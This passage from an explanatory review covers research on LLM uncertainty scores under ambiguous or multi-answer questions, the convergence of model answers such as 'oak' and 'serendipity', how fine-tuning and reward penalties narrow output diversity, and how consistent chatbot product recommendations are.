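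Stated confidence had the largest average loss, but the results varied widely between models. It remained competitive for GPT-4.1 but collapsed for Llama 3.3 70B. It also worked far better on settled questions for GPT-4.1 (a ratio of 0.855) than for Llama 3.1 8B (0.427). The average of 0.262 is therefore a poor guide to how well a leading model can judge its own answers.

Underspecified questions made the models look too certain. The models rarely asked for clarification. They chose one reading and answered it, often in the same way each time, so their measured uncertainty was lower than on clear questions they got wrong. A system that filtered answers by confidence would be more likely to let these answers through than ordinary mistakes. In a smaller test limited to scores that don't need token probabilities, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same pattern of decline as more kinds of question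 were added.

Answers to an underspecified question sometimes vary. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* gives the example "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" In some samples the model named Robert Borden, who served until July, and in others Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him. Measured uncertainty probably rises when a model gives similar weight to two readings and stays low when it strongly favours one. Steady answers are more dangerous for users because nothing about them suggests that the question had another reading.

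### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers distinguish between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model knows, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data. Better training could reduce epistemic uncertainty, such as uncertainty about where Oasis first played. But even a model with perfect knowledge of astronomy would have several correct answers to choose from if asked to "Name a moon of Jupiter", so that uncertainty is aleatoric. Many researchers also count the uncertainty from an underspecified question as aleatoric, although the user could remove it by saying more.

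Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, examined why scores that work well without aleatoric uncertainty fail when it is present. They contrast asking which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, which is insulin, with asking which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where metformin is one of several plausible answers. They compare the model's answer distribution, p, with a true distribution, p*, using a standard formula:

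total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

H(p*), the entropy of the true distribution, is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part, KL(p*‖p), measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is the sum of p* × ln(p*/p) over all the answers, and is 0 when the two distributions match.

On a settled question, p* gives all its probability to one answer. The aleatoric part is then 0, and the epistemic part is −ln of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Tomov and colleagues prove that semantic entropy must be informative in this case. If a model's answers are widely spread, no answer, including the right one, has a high probability. For example, if the most probable answer has a probability of 0.4, the epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because the model might give most of its probability to a wrong answer.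 But if the model is accurate on average and often confident, such mistakes can't be common.

Neither guarantee holds when there are several right answers. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the true distribution is the same, the epistemic uncertainty is 0. If only the third answer is right, the epistemic uncertainty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any answer distribution over K possible answers, the epistemic uncertainty could be 0 or at least ln K. No formula that uses only the model's answer distribution can distinguish between the two cases.

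Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem. If three models each put all their probability on a different answer, they disagree as much as possible. But if all three answers are right and equally likely under the true distribution p*, the average of the models' distributions is exactly p*.

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution of answers to each question by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions each right answer together with the subject. For a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for about 3,000 questions from two test sets, then checked how often each score put a pair of questions in the right order of epistemic uncertainty, where guessing would give 0.5.

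| Range across models | Settled trivia questions | Questions from MAQA | Questions from AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Simple probe of internal activity | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

These near-random results don't mean that the scores are useless for catching errors. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, yet this formula gives it infinite epistemic uncertainty because it assigns Anna no probability. The formula treats the frequency of mentions in Wikipedia as the truth, so a model's uncertainty is lowest when it gives each answer as often as Wikipedia mentions it. MACE and *Why Don't You Know?* instead marked answers as right or wrong, and the same kinds of score became less accurate but usually stayed well above chance.

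The impossibility proof is harder to dismiss. As the headache example shows, the same answer distribution can occur with a high or a low error rate. Telling these cases apart requires information beyond the distribution.

### Separating the sources of uncertainty

A system could respond better if it could identify the source of its uncertainty. If a fact is missing, it should search or abstain, and if the question is underspecified, it should ask the user what they mean. If the question has several right answers, it can give any of them.

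One approach is to rewrite the question. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write up to ten clarified versions of each question and then sampled ten answers to each version from the model under test. Their example asks who has won the most World Series in baseball, which could mean a team or a player. They split the uncertainty as follows:

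total entropy = average entropy within each reading + disagreement between readings

If the model always names the New York Yankees for the team and Yogi Berra for the player, the entropy within each reading is 0. All the uncertainty comes from the difference between the readings, so the method attributes it to the question. If the answers still vary after a clarification, it attributes that variation to missing knowledge. Walha and colleagues calculate entropy from numerical similarities between answers, so two answers with nearly the same meaning count as only slightly different.

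The method worked much better on AmbigInst, a synthetic test set, than on 200 real questions from AmbigQA. Its AUROC for telling ambiguous instructions from clear ones in AmbigInst was about 0.86 with both Phi-4 and LLaMA 4 Maverick. On AmbigQA, its AUROC was 0.69 with Phi-4 and 0.60 with LLaMA 4 Maverick. Semantic entropy did little better than chance on AmbigQA with Phi-4, at 0.53, and worse than chance with LLaMA 4 Maverick, at 0.46. The method also takes a lot of computation, since one question can require a hundred answers.

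Clarification is also poorly suited to questions with several right answers. "Name a moon of Jupiter" is already clear, so rewriting it should leave the model free to answer Europa or Io. The method would count that variation as missing knowledge because it occurs within a single reading of the question. Tomov and colleagues point out that clarification deals with unclear wording, not with questions that have several right answers no matter how they are phrased.

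Another approach is to have a second model read the varying answers and diagnose why they differ. In the Canadian example, the dates in the answers show that they differ over what "in 1920" means, not over who held office. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* tested this approach by clarifying each question and measuring how far the entropy fell. For Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA, it fell by 37% when the second model had attributed the variation to ambiguity in the question and by 24% when it had attributed it to missing knowledge. This difference is in the expected direction but modest, and it was smaller for GPT-3.5 on a set of science questions, where the figures were 28% and 24%. The study did not directly measure how often the diagnosis was right.

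The method also examines only questions whose answers vary a lot, so it would miss the underspecified questions that models answer consistently, which are the ones confidence scores already fail to flag.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tried learning from labelled examples. They trained one small network to estimate the probability, a, that a question is ambiguous, and two others to predict errors from confidence scores, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones. They then combined the predictions:

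predicted error = (1 − a) × prediction for clear questions + a × prediction for ambiguous questions

For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, this raised the rejection ratio for semantic entropy from 0.641 to 0.759. The gain was much smaller when the error predictors already had six scores, with the ratio rising from 0.787 to 0.795 on TriviaQA and from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA.

The network detected ambiguity only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA. It gave a 0.53 probability of being ambiguous to "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", which has two defensible answers, but it also gave 0.44 to "How many lines are there in a sonnet?", which has only one.

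It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from detecting ambiguity. When the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the actual ambiguity labels, semantic entropy's ratio on TriviaQA rose only to 0.673. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The estimates may also contain information about errors that has nothing to do with ambiguity. For the weakest of the six scores, the estimates raised the ratio from 0.204 to 0.568, while the actual labels lowered it slightly to 0.196.

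## Which answer does a model give when many are right?

When many answers are right, a model usually gives the one that other models give. When 105 models were asked to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". A confidence score can be misleading when the right answers a model gives vary, but for many everyday questions they hardly vary.

### The One-Word Census

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, sent each model 96 short requests. Ninety-five had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." and the other was "Pick a word." The models came from more than twenty developers and ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. Almost all the models received each request eight times, each time in a new conversation at temperature 1. Because the answers were single words, Parikh could count exact matches instead of using software to judge whether two answers were similar.

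| Request | Modal answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name a desert | Sahara | 99% |
| Name a tree | oak | 95% |
| Name a vegetable | carrot | 92% |
| Pick a word | serendipity | 46% |
| Name a gemstone | diamond | 30% |
| Name a virtue | honesty | 23% |

The most common answer made up at least 80% of answers in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. The strangest result is that the models chose "serendipity" most often when they could choose any English word. They gave 122 different words, but the second most common, "apple", made up only 5% of the answers.

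When models didn't give the most common answer, they mostly gave the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and mango made up 77% of the fruits other than apple.

The one-word limit doesn't explain the agreement. When Parikh dropped the limit and took the first answer in each reply, oak still made up 95% of the answers. The limit did matter for people's names. For a painter, Picasso led the one-word answers, while Vincent van Gogh led the longer replies. Small, weak models don't explain the agreement either, because the 87 models from major developers agreed slightly more than the full group.

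All of these answers are correct, and a model that always says "oak" has a total correct probability of 1 for that question. But the popularity of an answer such as "oak" among models is not evidence that it is better than another correct answer, such as "beech."

### Are people any more varied?

People also favor some correct answers over others, such as "oak" when asked to name a tree. Parikh compared the models with people using published norms that record what people wrote first when asked for examples of a category. Across the 20 categories that matched, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. For trees, oak made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's. Orange was the first fruit 14% of people named, but the models gave it only three times in 828 answers.

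Countries were the clearest exception. The people were American, and two thirds of them named the United States. Of the models' 820 answers, two were the United States, and the rest were Japan, France, Canada and other countries.

This was not a matched experiment, because the people were US undergraduates in about 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave one word. A broader group of people would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap. The shared categories are also more likely to have an obvious typical member, so the 69% overstates how concentrated the models' answers are across all 96.

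The wording of the request also affects the answer. Diamond made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when the request used the norms' phrase, "a precious stone". For six categories where the phrasing differed from the norms', Parikh reran the requests with the norms' exact wording on 44 of the models.

Comparing eight answers from each model with one from each person also mixes differences within a model with differences between models. Parikh therefore gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. In this fairer comparison, the top answer still had 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The models' votes were about as varied as if they had been split evenly among 2.2 answers, and the people's among 8.9. One person might well say "oak" every time too, but different people often give different answers, while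 different models usually give the same one.

### Do models echo the commonest word?

Parikh tested whether models agree because they give whichever word occurs most often in text, using a list of word frequencies compiled from many collections of text. Among the words that at least one model gave for each category, the modal answer was the most common in text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only four of 828 vegetable answers. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words the models picked.

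Parikh also calculated that if a model drew from the candidates in proportion to their frequency, the modal answer would have an average share of 12%. Its actual share was 63%. Frequency does have some influence, since more common words tended to get more answers within a category (an average correlation of 0.30), but it doesn't determine which answer the model gives most often or explain the size of that answer's lead.

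The test rules out the possibility that models simply repeat the most frequent words, but they could still be imitating how people answer when asked for an example. Most mentions of potatoes are in recipes and shopping lists, where nobody is giving an example of a vegetable. A model learns to predict the word that follows a request for an example, and a word could be typical in that position but uncommon elsewhere. Nobody has yet counted how often "oak" or "serendipity" appears in that position in a training set.

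### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer, such as requests for stories, slogans and ideas. They chose 100 of these and sampled 50 responses to each from more than 70 models. They converted each response to a vector, so that responses with similar meanings had a cosine similarity near 1. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the model's responses was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

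The best-known example in "Artificial Hivemind" is the request for a metaphor about time. The paper plots 1,250 responses from 25 models on a two-dimensional map and describes two clusters, one built on "time is a river" and a smaller one on "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that description. They collected 750 new time metaphors from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. Some responses offered several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. In 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. One idea dominated, followed by a long tail of rare ones, with no second cluster. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve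 topics they tried.

Their other main objection is to the baseline. The original study compared its similarity scores with the scores for randomly paired responses to different requests, which are close to 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that, because they share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

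In one of the original tests, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times as many. So the models do repeat themselves, but less than the first comparison implied. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes two visible regions on the map and acknowledges that random pairs are not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the answers are highly concentrated, with a river in 80% or 90% of the metaphors. But neither study has human responses to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might do it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid online participants, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. For now, the human norms in Parikh's census are better evidence that models' answers are narrower than people's, though only for single words.

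### Similar answers, identifiable models

Models still differ enough for their answers to identify them. In *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), forty one-word answers identified the right model from 94 candidates 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. Five answers were enough 28% of the time.

The method starts with a count of how often each model gave each answer to each question. It then scores a new set of answers against every model by adding up

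log((times the model gave this answer + 0.1) / (all its answers to the question + 0.1 × number of possible answers))

and picks the model with the highest total. The 0.1 prevents a single new answer from ruling a model out.

This is compatible with the agreement in the census. Picking one model out of 94 takes about 6.6 bits, or only 0.16 bits per question over forty questions. Most answers reveal almost nothing about which model gave them, but models tend to repeat their unusual answers. A model that names "petrichor" as a smell, where most models name lavender, is likely to name it again. Answers that a model gives only occasionally also help identify it. On the 66 questions with complete data, using the full counts identified the model 92% of the time, compared with 76% when matching only each model's favourite answers.

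Parikh used the method to check 96 services that sell access to open models, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One service sold as Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4. Added instructions make identification harder, and telling the models "You are a helpful assistant" lowered accuracy by six to nine points.

### When in training do the favourites appear?

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training. Parikh ran the census on three such series, making each request 20 times at each stage. The table shows how often each copy gave the most common answer among the 105 models.

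| | Base model | After SFT | After preference tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The largest change comes with SFT, and later stages have little effect. But a base model often continues the text without answering, so part of the change is learning to answer. To avoid this problem, Parikh compared the probabilities the models gave to about six leading answers in each category. The base models already ranked the modal answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the largest OLMo model, SFT didn't raise that share, but it increased the modal answer's probability relative to the others from 0.44 to 0.58.

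Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, reached a similar conclusion with metaphors. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time", base models compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before it, Llama 3.1 8B chose a river 87% of the time, while OLMo 3 chose a thief 85% of the time and Qwen3 did so 76% of the time. Sounding like an assistant seems to be enough to make a model favour one answer, though the favourite can differ between models.

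They then fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, adding one chosen metaphor for each of five topics. If the model already favoured that metaphor, a single example raised its share to between 48% and 92%. If the metaphor was the model's sixth choice, its share stayed between 1% and 12%. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model kept writing about rivers.

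Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify a favourite but not introduce one. This is too strong, because in their own results the model learned the implausible metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies. "Serendipity" also seems to contradict the claim. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never produced it in 199 tries at picking a word, but after SFT it was the top answer, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, but some of those include a simulated random-word tool that returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. These examples may have taught the model to favour the word, but nobody has retrained it without them to check. Preference tuning then cut the word's share to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%, so later training doesn't always strengthen a favourite.

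### The case against preference tuning

Other studies attribute more of the loss of variety to preference tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Mingyi Liu in which SFT preserved variety and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, reduced it. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the poems written by a 70-billion-parameter Tülu model differed in meaning. Their diversity score fell from 20.8% after SFT to 10.8% after DPO. However, the base model had scored 45.4%, so SFT had already removed more than half of the variety.

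The training examples probably matter as much as the training stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B that went through the same three stages with different data. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
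|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version learned from the written reasoning of only two other models and lost most of its variety at once. The Instruct version learned from a broader set of examples and lost more of its variety later. Both ended up with nearly the same amount of variety. When the developers skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, it kept 93% of its variety.

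This comparison can't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the method, because it covers only two versions and Instruct's SFT started from a copy of Think. It does explain how studies of different models could find different stages responsible and all be right about the models they tested. Two DeepSeek models built on the same base also differed. V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the census categories, while V3.2 did so in only seven.

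Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, since a base model makes more mistakes and mistakes come in many forms. Karouzos and colleagues checked how much of the narrowing remained when they counted only correct outputs. On a test of following instructions, 83% of it remained, but on a set of short programming problems only 38% did. Narrowing is also not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the human text they are meant to match, and that fine-tuning can correct both too much and too little variety.

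### How a reward can favour one right answer

If all the right answers earn the same reward, it isn't obvious why reinforcement learning should prefer one of them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues explain how it can in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026). Developers usually don't maximise the reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's old answer distribution, measured by the KL divergence:

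objective = average reward − β × KL(new distribution ‖ old distribution)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximises this objective has a known form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

For any two answers, this gives

new ratio = old ratio × exp(difference in reward / β)

Suppose a model is twice as likely to answer "oak" as "maple". If both answers receive the same reward, the exponential is 1 and oak remains twice as likely. Training does not even them out, however long it runs. Now suppose oak receives 0.01 more reward, perhaps because the judges find it slightly more natural. With β at 0.01, oak becomes about 5.4 times as likely as maple. With β at 0.001, it becomes about 44,000 times as likely, and maple effectively disappears. A tiny difference in reward can therefore eliminate a good answer even when the algorithm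 optimizes the objective correctly.

Zhang and colleagues argue that preference data contains just this sort of small difference, because people like familiar text. They model the reward as

reward = quality + α × ln(old probability)

where α measures the raters' taste for typical replies. Putting this into the formula above gives, for answers of equal quality,

new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + α/β)

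This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, which matches a temperature of 0.5. In the invented example of Jupiter's moons, that raised Europa's share from 45% to 65%. A weaker penalty makes the effect stronger. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, Europa's share would be about 98%.

The 0.57 is one of two estimates that Zhang and colleagues obtained from 6,874 pairs of replies with the same correctness ratings. The other is 0.65. Raters tended to find the more probable reply more helpful. But two equally correct replies can still differ in clarity or completeness, so raters may have preferred some of the more probable replies because they were better written.

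*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers have to tune carefully. The formula fits that view fairly well, since a larger β keeps a model closer to its old variety. But narrowing doesn't require the penalty. OLMo's reinforcement learning stage didn't use one, yet it removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct version on a set of school mathematics problems.

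The analysis also suggests fixing this by adding a bonus to the reward for good answers that the old model rarely gave. In the example, the bonus for maple would be β × ln 2, enough to make it as likely as oak. GX-Chen and colleagues report that their version of this method made language models' answers more varied without making them worse.

### Does thinking make the choice less predictable?

One might expect a model that thinks first to consider more trees. The census found the opposite. Parikh scores how unconventional an answer is by its surprisal:

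surprisal = −log₂((times other models gave this answer + 1) / (all their answers + number of distinct answers))

An answer that nearly every other model gives has a surprisal close to 0 bits, and each extra bit means the answer is half as common. Models' average surprisal ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. For 25 models that let users switch thinking off, the average was 1.54 bits with default settings and 2.10 bits without thinking. On average, 22 of them gave more conventional answers with default settings.

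Karouzos and colleagues found that switching off thinking did not restore variety in OLMo's Think models. They compared a model's answers with one another, whereas Parikh compared them with other models' answers. If a model switched from consistently giving one answer to consistently giving another that was less popular with other models, only Parikh's score would change. The OLMo tests also covered mostly longer tasks, and in story writing, variety rose slightly with thinking off.

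### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but it also makes wrong answers more likely, as the Jupiter example showed.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, looked for the cause in 14 models. At a given point in a response, they took the candidates for the next token, completed the text from each, and had another model judge whether the result made sense. A few good tokens held most of the probability. The less likely tokens formed a long tail, with good and bad ones mixed together. A higher temperature moves probability into the whole tail, so nonsense gets much of it before the rare good answers gain a useful share.

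Nucleus sampling cuts off the tail of unlikely tokens, but no cutoff cleanly separates good tokens from bad ones. A strict cutoff removes many good tokens along with the bad, and a loose one keeps both. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking good tokens above bad ones. The losses from a strict cutoff multiply over a long response. If a cutoff strict enough to exclude nonsense discards 20% of the good continuations at each of ten steps, only about 11% of the good responses remain possible.

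Other tests also give little reason to rely on sampling settings to control how much answers vary. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers that structure a chat make answers more alike, even at high temperatures. Jiang and colleagues set the temperature to 2 and used min-p, a cutoff that adapts to the model's confidence, but 81% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. A service may also ignore the temperature setting. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, the answers from 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before. These included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

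### Asking for something unusual

Asking models for an unusual answer changes what they say, but they tend to agree on what counts as unusual. Parikh asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit. They gave 12 different fruits, compared with four when asked just to name a fruit, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

Longer instructions have a moderate effect on metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery and one that told it to avoid whatever most language models would write. Under the strongest instruction, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that Claude could classify. But the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled, and the small increase in the number of distinct ideas could be due to chance. The researchers didn't test whether the metaphors were any good.

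### Asking for several answers

Asking for several answers at once produces more variety, because a list of five different trees can't name oak five times. Zhang and colleagues also ask for the probability of each answer, a method they call verbalized sampling. They argue that the most typical reply to such a request is a range of answers, so a model that always gives the typical reply will still produce variety.

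Asking the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model for several poems with their probabilities raised the poems' diversity from 10.8% to about 30%, around two thirds of the base model's level. When asked directly for a US state, models kept naming California and Texas. When Claude Sonnet 4 was asked for states with probabilities, its percentages were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Across 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, asking for probabilities produced more of the right answers than asking directly, with hardly any wrong ones.

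It is less clear that the probabilities are what helps. People rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |

A plain list gave nearly all the benefit for jokes, but also asking for probabilities helped somewhat with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage to asking for probabilities on simple questions with many answers. After 50 answers, GPT-4o had covered 90% of the right ones when simply asked for all of them and 84% when also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 89% and 90%. A plain list is therefore a reasonable first choice for facts. It shouldn't be too long, because a model that runs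 out of real items may invent some, and Zhang and colleagues found that quality fell when they asked for too many at once.

A model choosing one item from a list may go back to its usual answer, but a program can make the choice instead. Zhang and colleagues did this in simulated conversations in which one model tried to persuade another to give to charity. At each turn, the second model proposed several replies and the program drew one at random, in some runs weighted by the probabilities the model had stated. This brought the donations closer to those of real people than when the model gave a single reply.

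## How far can a model's recommendations be trusted?

A recommendation usually combines facts that anyone can check with a choice that depends on what the user wants. A model can get every fact right and still recommend the wrong thing for that user.

### A laptop for a student

Suppose a student with €800 asks which laptop to buy for university, and a chatbot recommends laptop A because it is light. The table describes three invented laptops, with scores from 0 to 1 for portability and graphics.

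| | Price | Weight | Portability | Graphics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop A | €780 | 1.2 kg | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Laptop B | €750 | 2.1 kg | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Laptop C | €790 | 2.3 kg | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Reliability here means accuracy, because laptop A's existence, price and weight are matters of fact. Some errors matter more than others. The advice still holds if laptop A actually weighs 1.3 kg, but not if it costs €880, which the student can't afford.

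The student mentioned only a budget, and the chatbot assumed that low weight matters most. That assumption suits a history student who carries the laptop to lectures better than an architecture student who runs 3D software. A chatbot handles criteria reliably if it uses the ones the student gave and either asks about the rest or states its assumptions.

The final choice is a judgement question. If a student cares about both portability and graphics, one way to combine them is

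score = w × portability + (1 − w) × graphics

where w is the importance of portability, from 0 to 1. Laptop A beats laptop B if w is above about 0.45 and loses if it is below. Two advisers who agree on every fact can therefore recommend different laptops. But laptop C is worse than B on every measure, including price, so recommending it would be a mistake whichever of these things the student cares about. A reliable choice follows from accurate facts and the asker's criteria, and more than one choice may qualify.

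How convincing a model's explanation sounds is a poor guide to whether its facts are accurate. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommenders built on language models, reports a gap between experts' ratings of the recommenders' explanations and the accuracy of those explanations in automated checks.

### Why repetition is weak evidence

When a question has a settled answer, getting the same answer repeatedly from a model is some evidence that it is true, while varying answers are a reason for doubt, though models also repeat popular errors. Neither inference works well for laptop recommendations. A model may alternate between laptops A and B because it has little information about either, or because both are good options. If it recommends A ten times out of ten, it may have matched A to the student's needs, or A may be the laptop it names by default, much as it names "oak" when asked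 for a tree.

Changing the request is more informative than repeating it. If the student mentions 3D software and the chatbot still recommends A, the choice probably didn't depend on the student's needs.

The facts, however, should stay the same. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a way to train a model to give the same information no matter how people word a request. One of its examples is product warranties, where every customer should get the same terms. It acknowledges that consistency is not always desirable.

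### How much do recommendations change?

Rand Fishkin of SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that tracks AI answers, had 600 volunteers run 12 prompts nearly 3,000 times in ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI. Search Engine Land reports that the chance of getting the same list of brands or products twice was under 1 in 100. A brand's rank varied more than how often it appeared, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*.

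Identical lists are a very strict test. Suppose ten laptops suit a student equally well and a model names five of them at random. There are 252 possible lists, so two replies will contain the same five laptops only once in 252 tries, even though every laptop in both replies is a good one. A better measure is

overlap = items in both lists / different items in the two lists combined

In this example, the overlap averages about 0.35.

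Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap for real products in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. They took 117 questions from logs of people's chatbot conversations and asked each one three times on ChatGPT and Gemini, both logged out, and on Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI Overview above its results.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between repeats | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
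| Replies that called a product "best" | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Replies with a first-person preference, such as "my pick" | 79% | 7% | 2% |

The percentages cover replies that recommended at least one product or brand. ChatGPT sounded the most decisive, yet its recommendations changed the most. Two of its replies to the same question overlapped about as much as a ChatGPT reply and an AI Overview did. The real overlaps are somewhat higher, because the comparison counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. The study did not check whether the recommended products were good or the prices were right.

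Stability also depends on the market. *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs* (2025) asked ten models for 20 apps for each of 100 tasks and repeated every request ten times. It scored the similarity of the lists from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top places. On average, lists from the same model scored 0.68 against one another, while lists from different models scored 0.43. The score within a model was 0.91 for streaming music but 0.30 for changing fonts. The score between models was only 0.04 for financial calculators.

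A few apps dominate music streaming, so a steady list there may only reflect which apps are famous. For fonts, the scores can't show whether a changing list means that many apps are equally good or that the models know little about any of them.

### Do models favour famous brands?

*The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) tests whether language models favour well-known brands. The researchers asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar 80 shopping questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty in Italy. They repeated each question with and without web search, and with and without a description of the buyer, for a total of 19,200 answers. The most popular fifth of brands, measured by Google searches for their names, appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. The researchers did not measure quality, so some of this preference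 may be deserved.

Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, they found only limited evidence of popularity bias. They asked six models, without search, for up to five brands in each of five product categories, 40 times per model. Every list of cordless drills included DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi, but none included Craftsman or Black+Decker, which are also large brands. L.L.Bean never appeared in the lists of hiking jackets.

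The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Malthouse and colleagues measured popularity by a commercial score for how readily a brand comes to mind. When they compared recommendations with other signs of prominence, Google search interest was the best predictor, which is close to the measure Monaco and colleagues used. Models seem to favour brands that people look up and discuss online, which aren't always the ones that come to mind first. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a reason. Models' judgements of which names were popular followed how often the names occurred in training text more closely than they followed popularity on Wikipedia.

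The bias may differ for films. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models favoured popular films less than traditional recommendation systems did.

### The same product under another name

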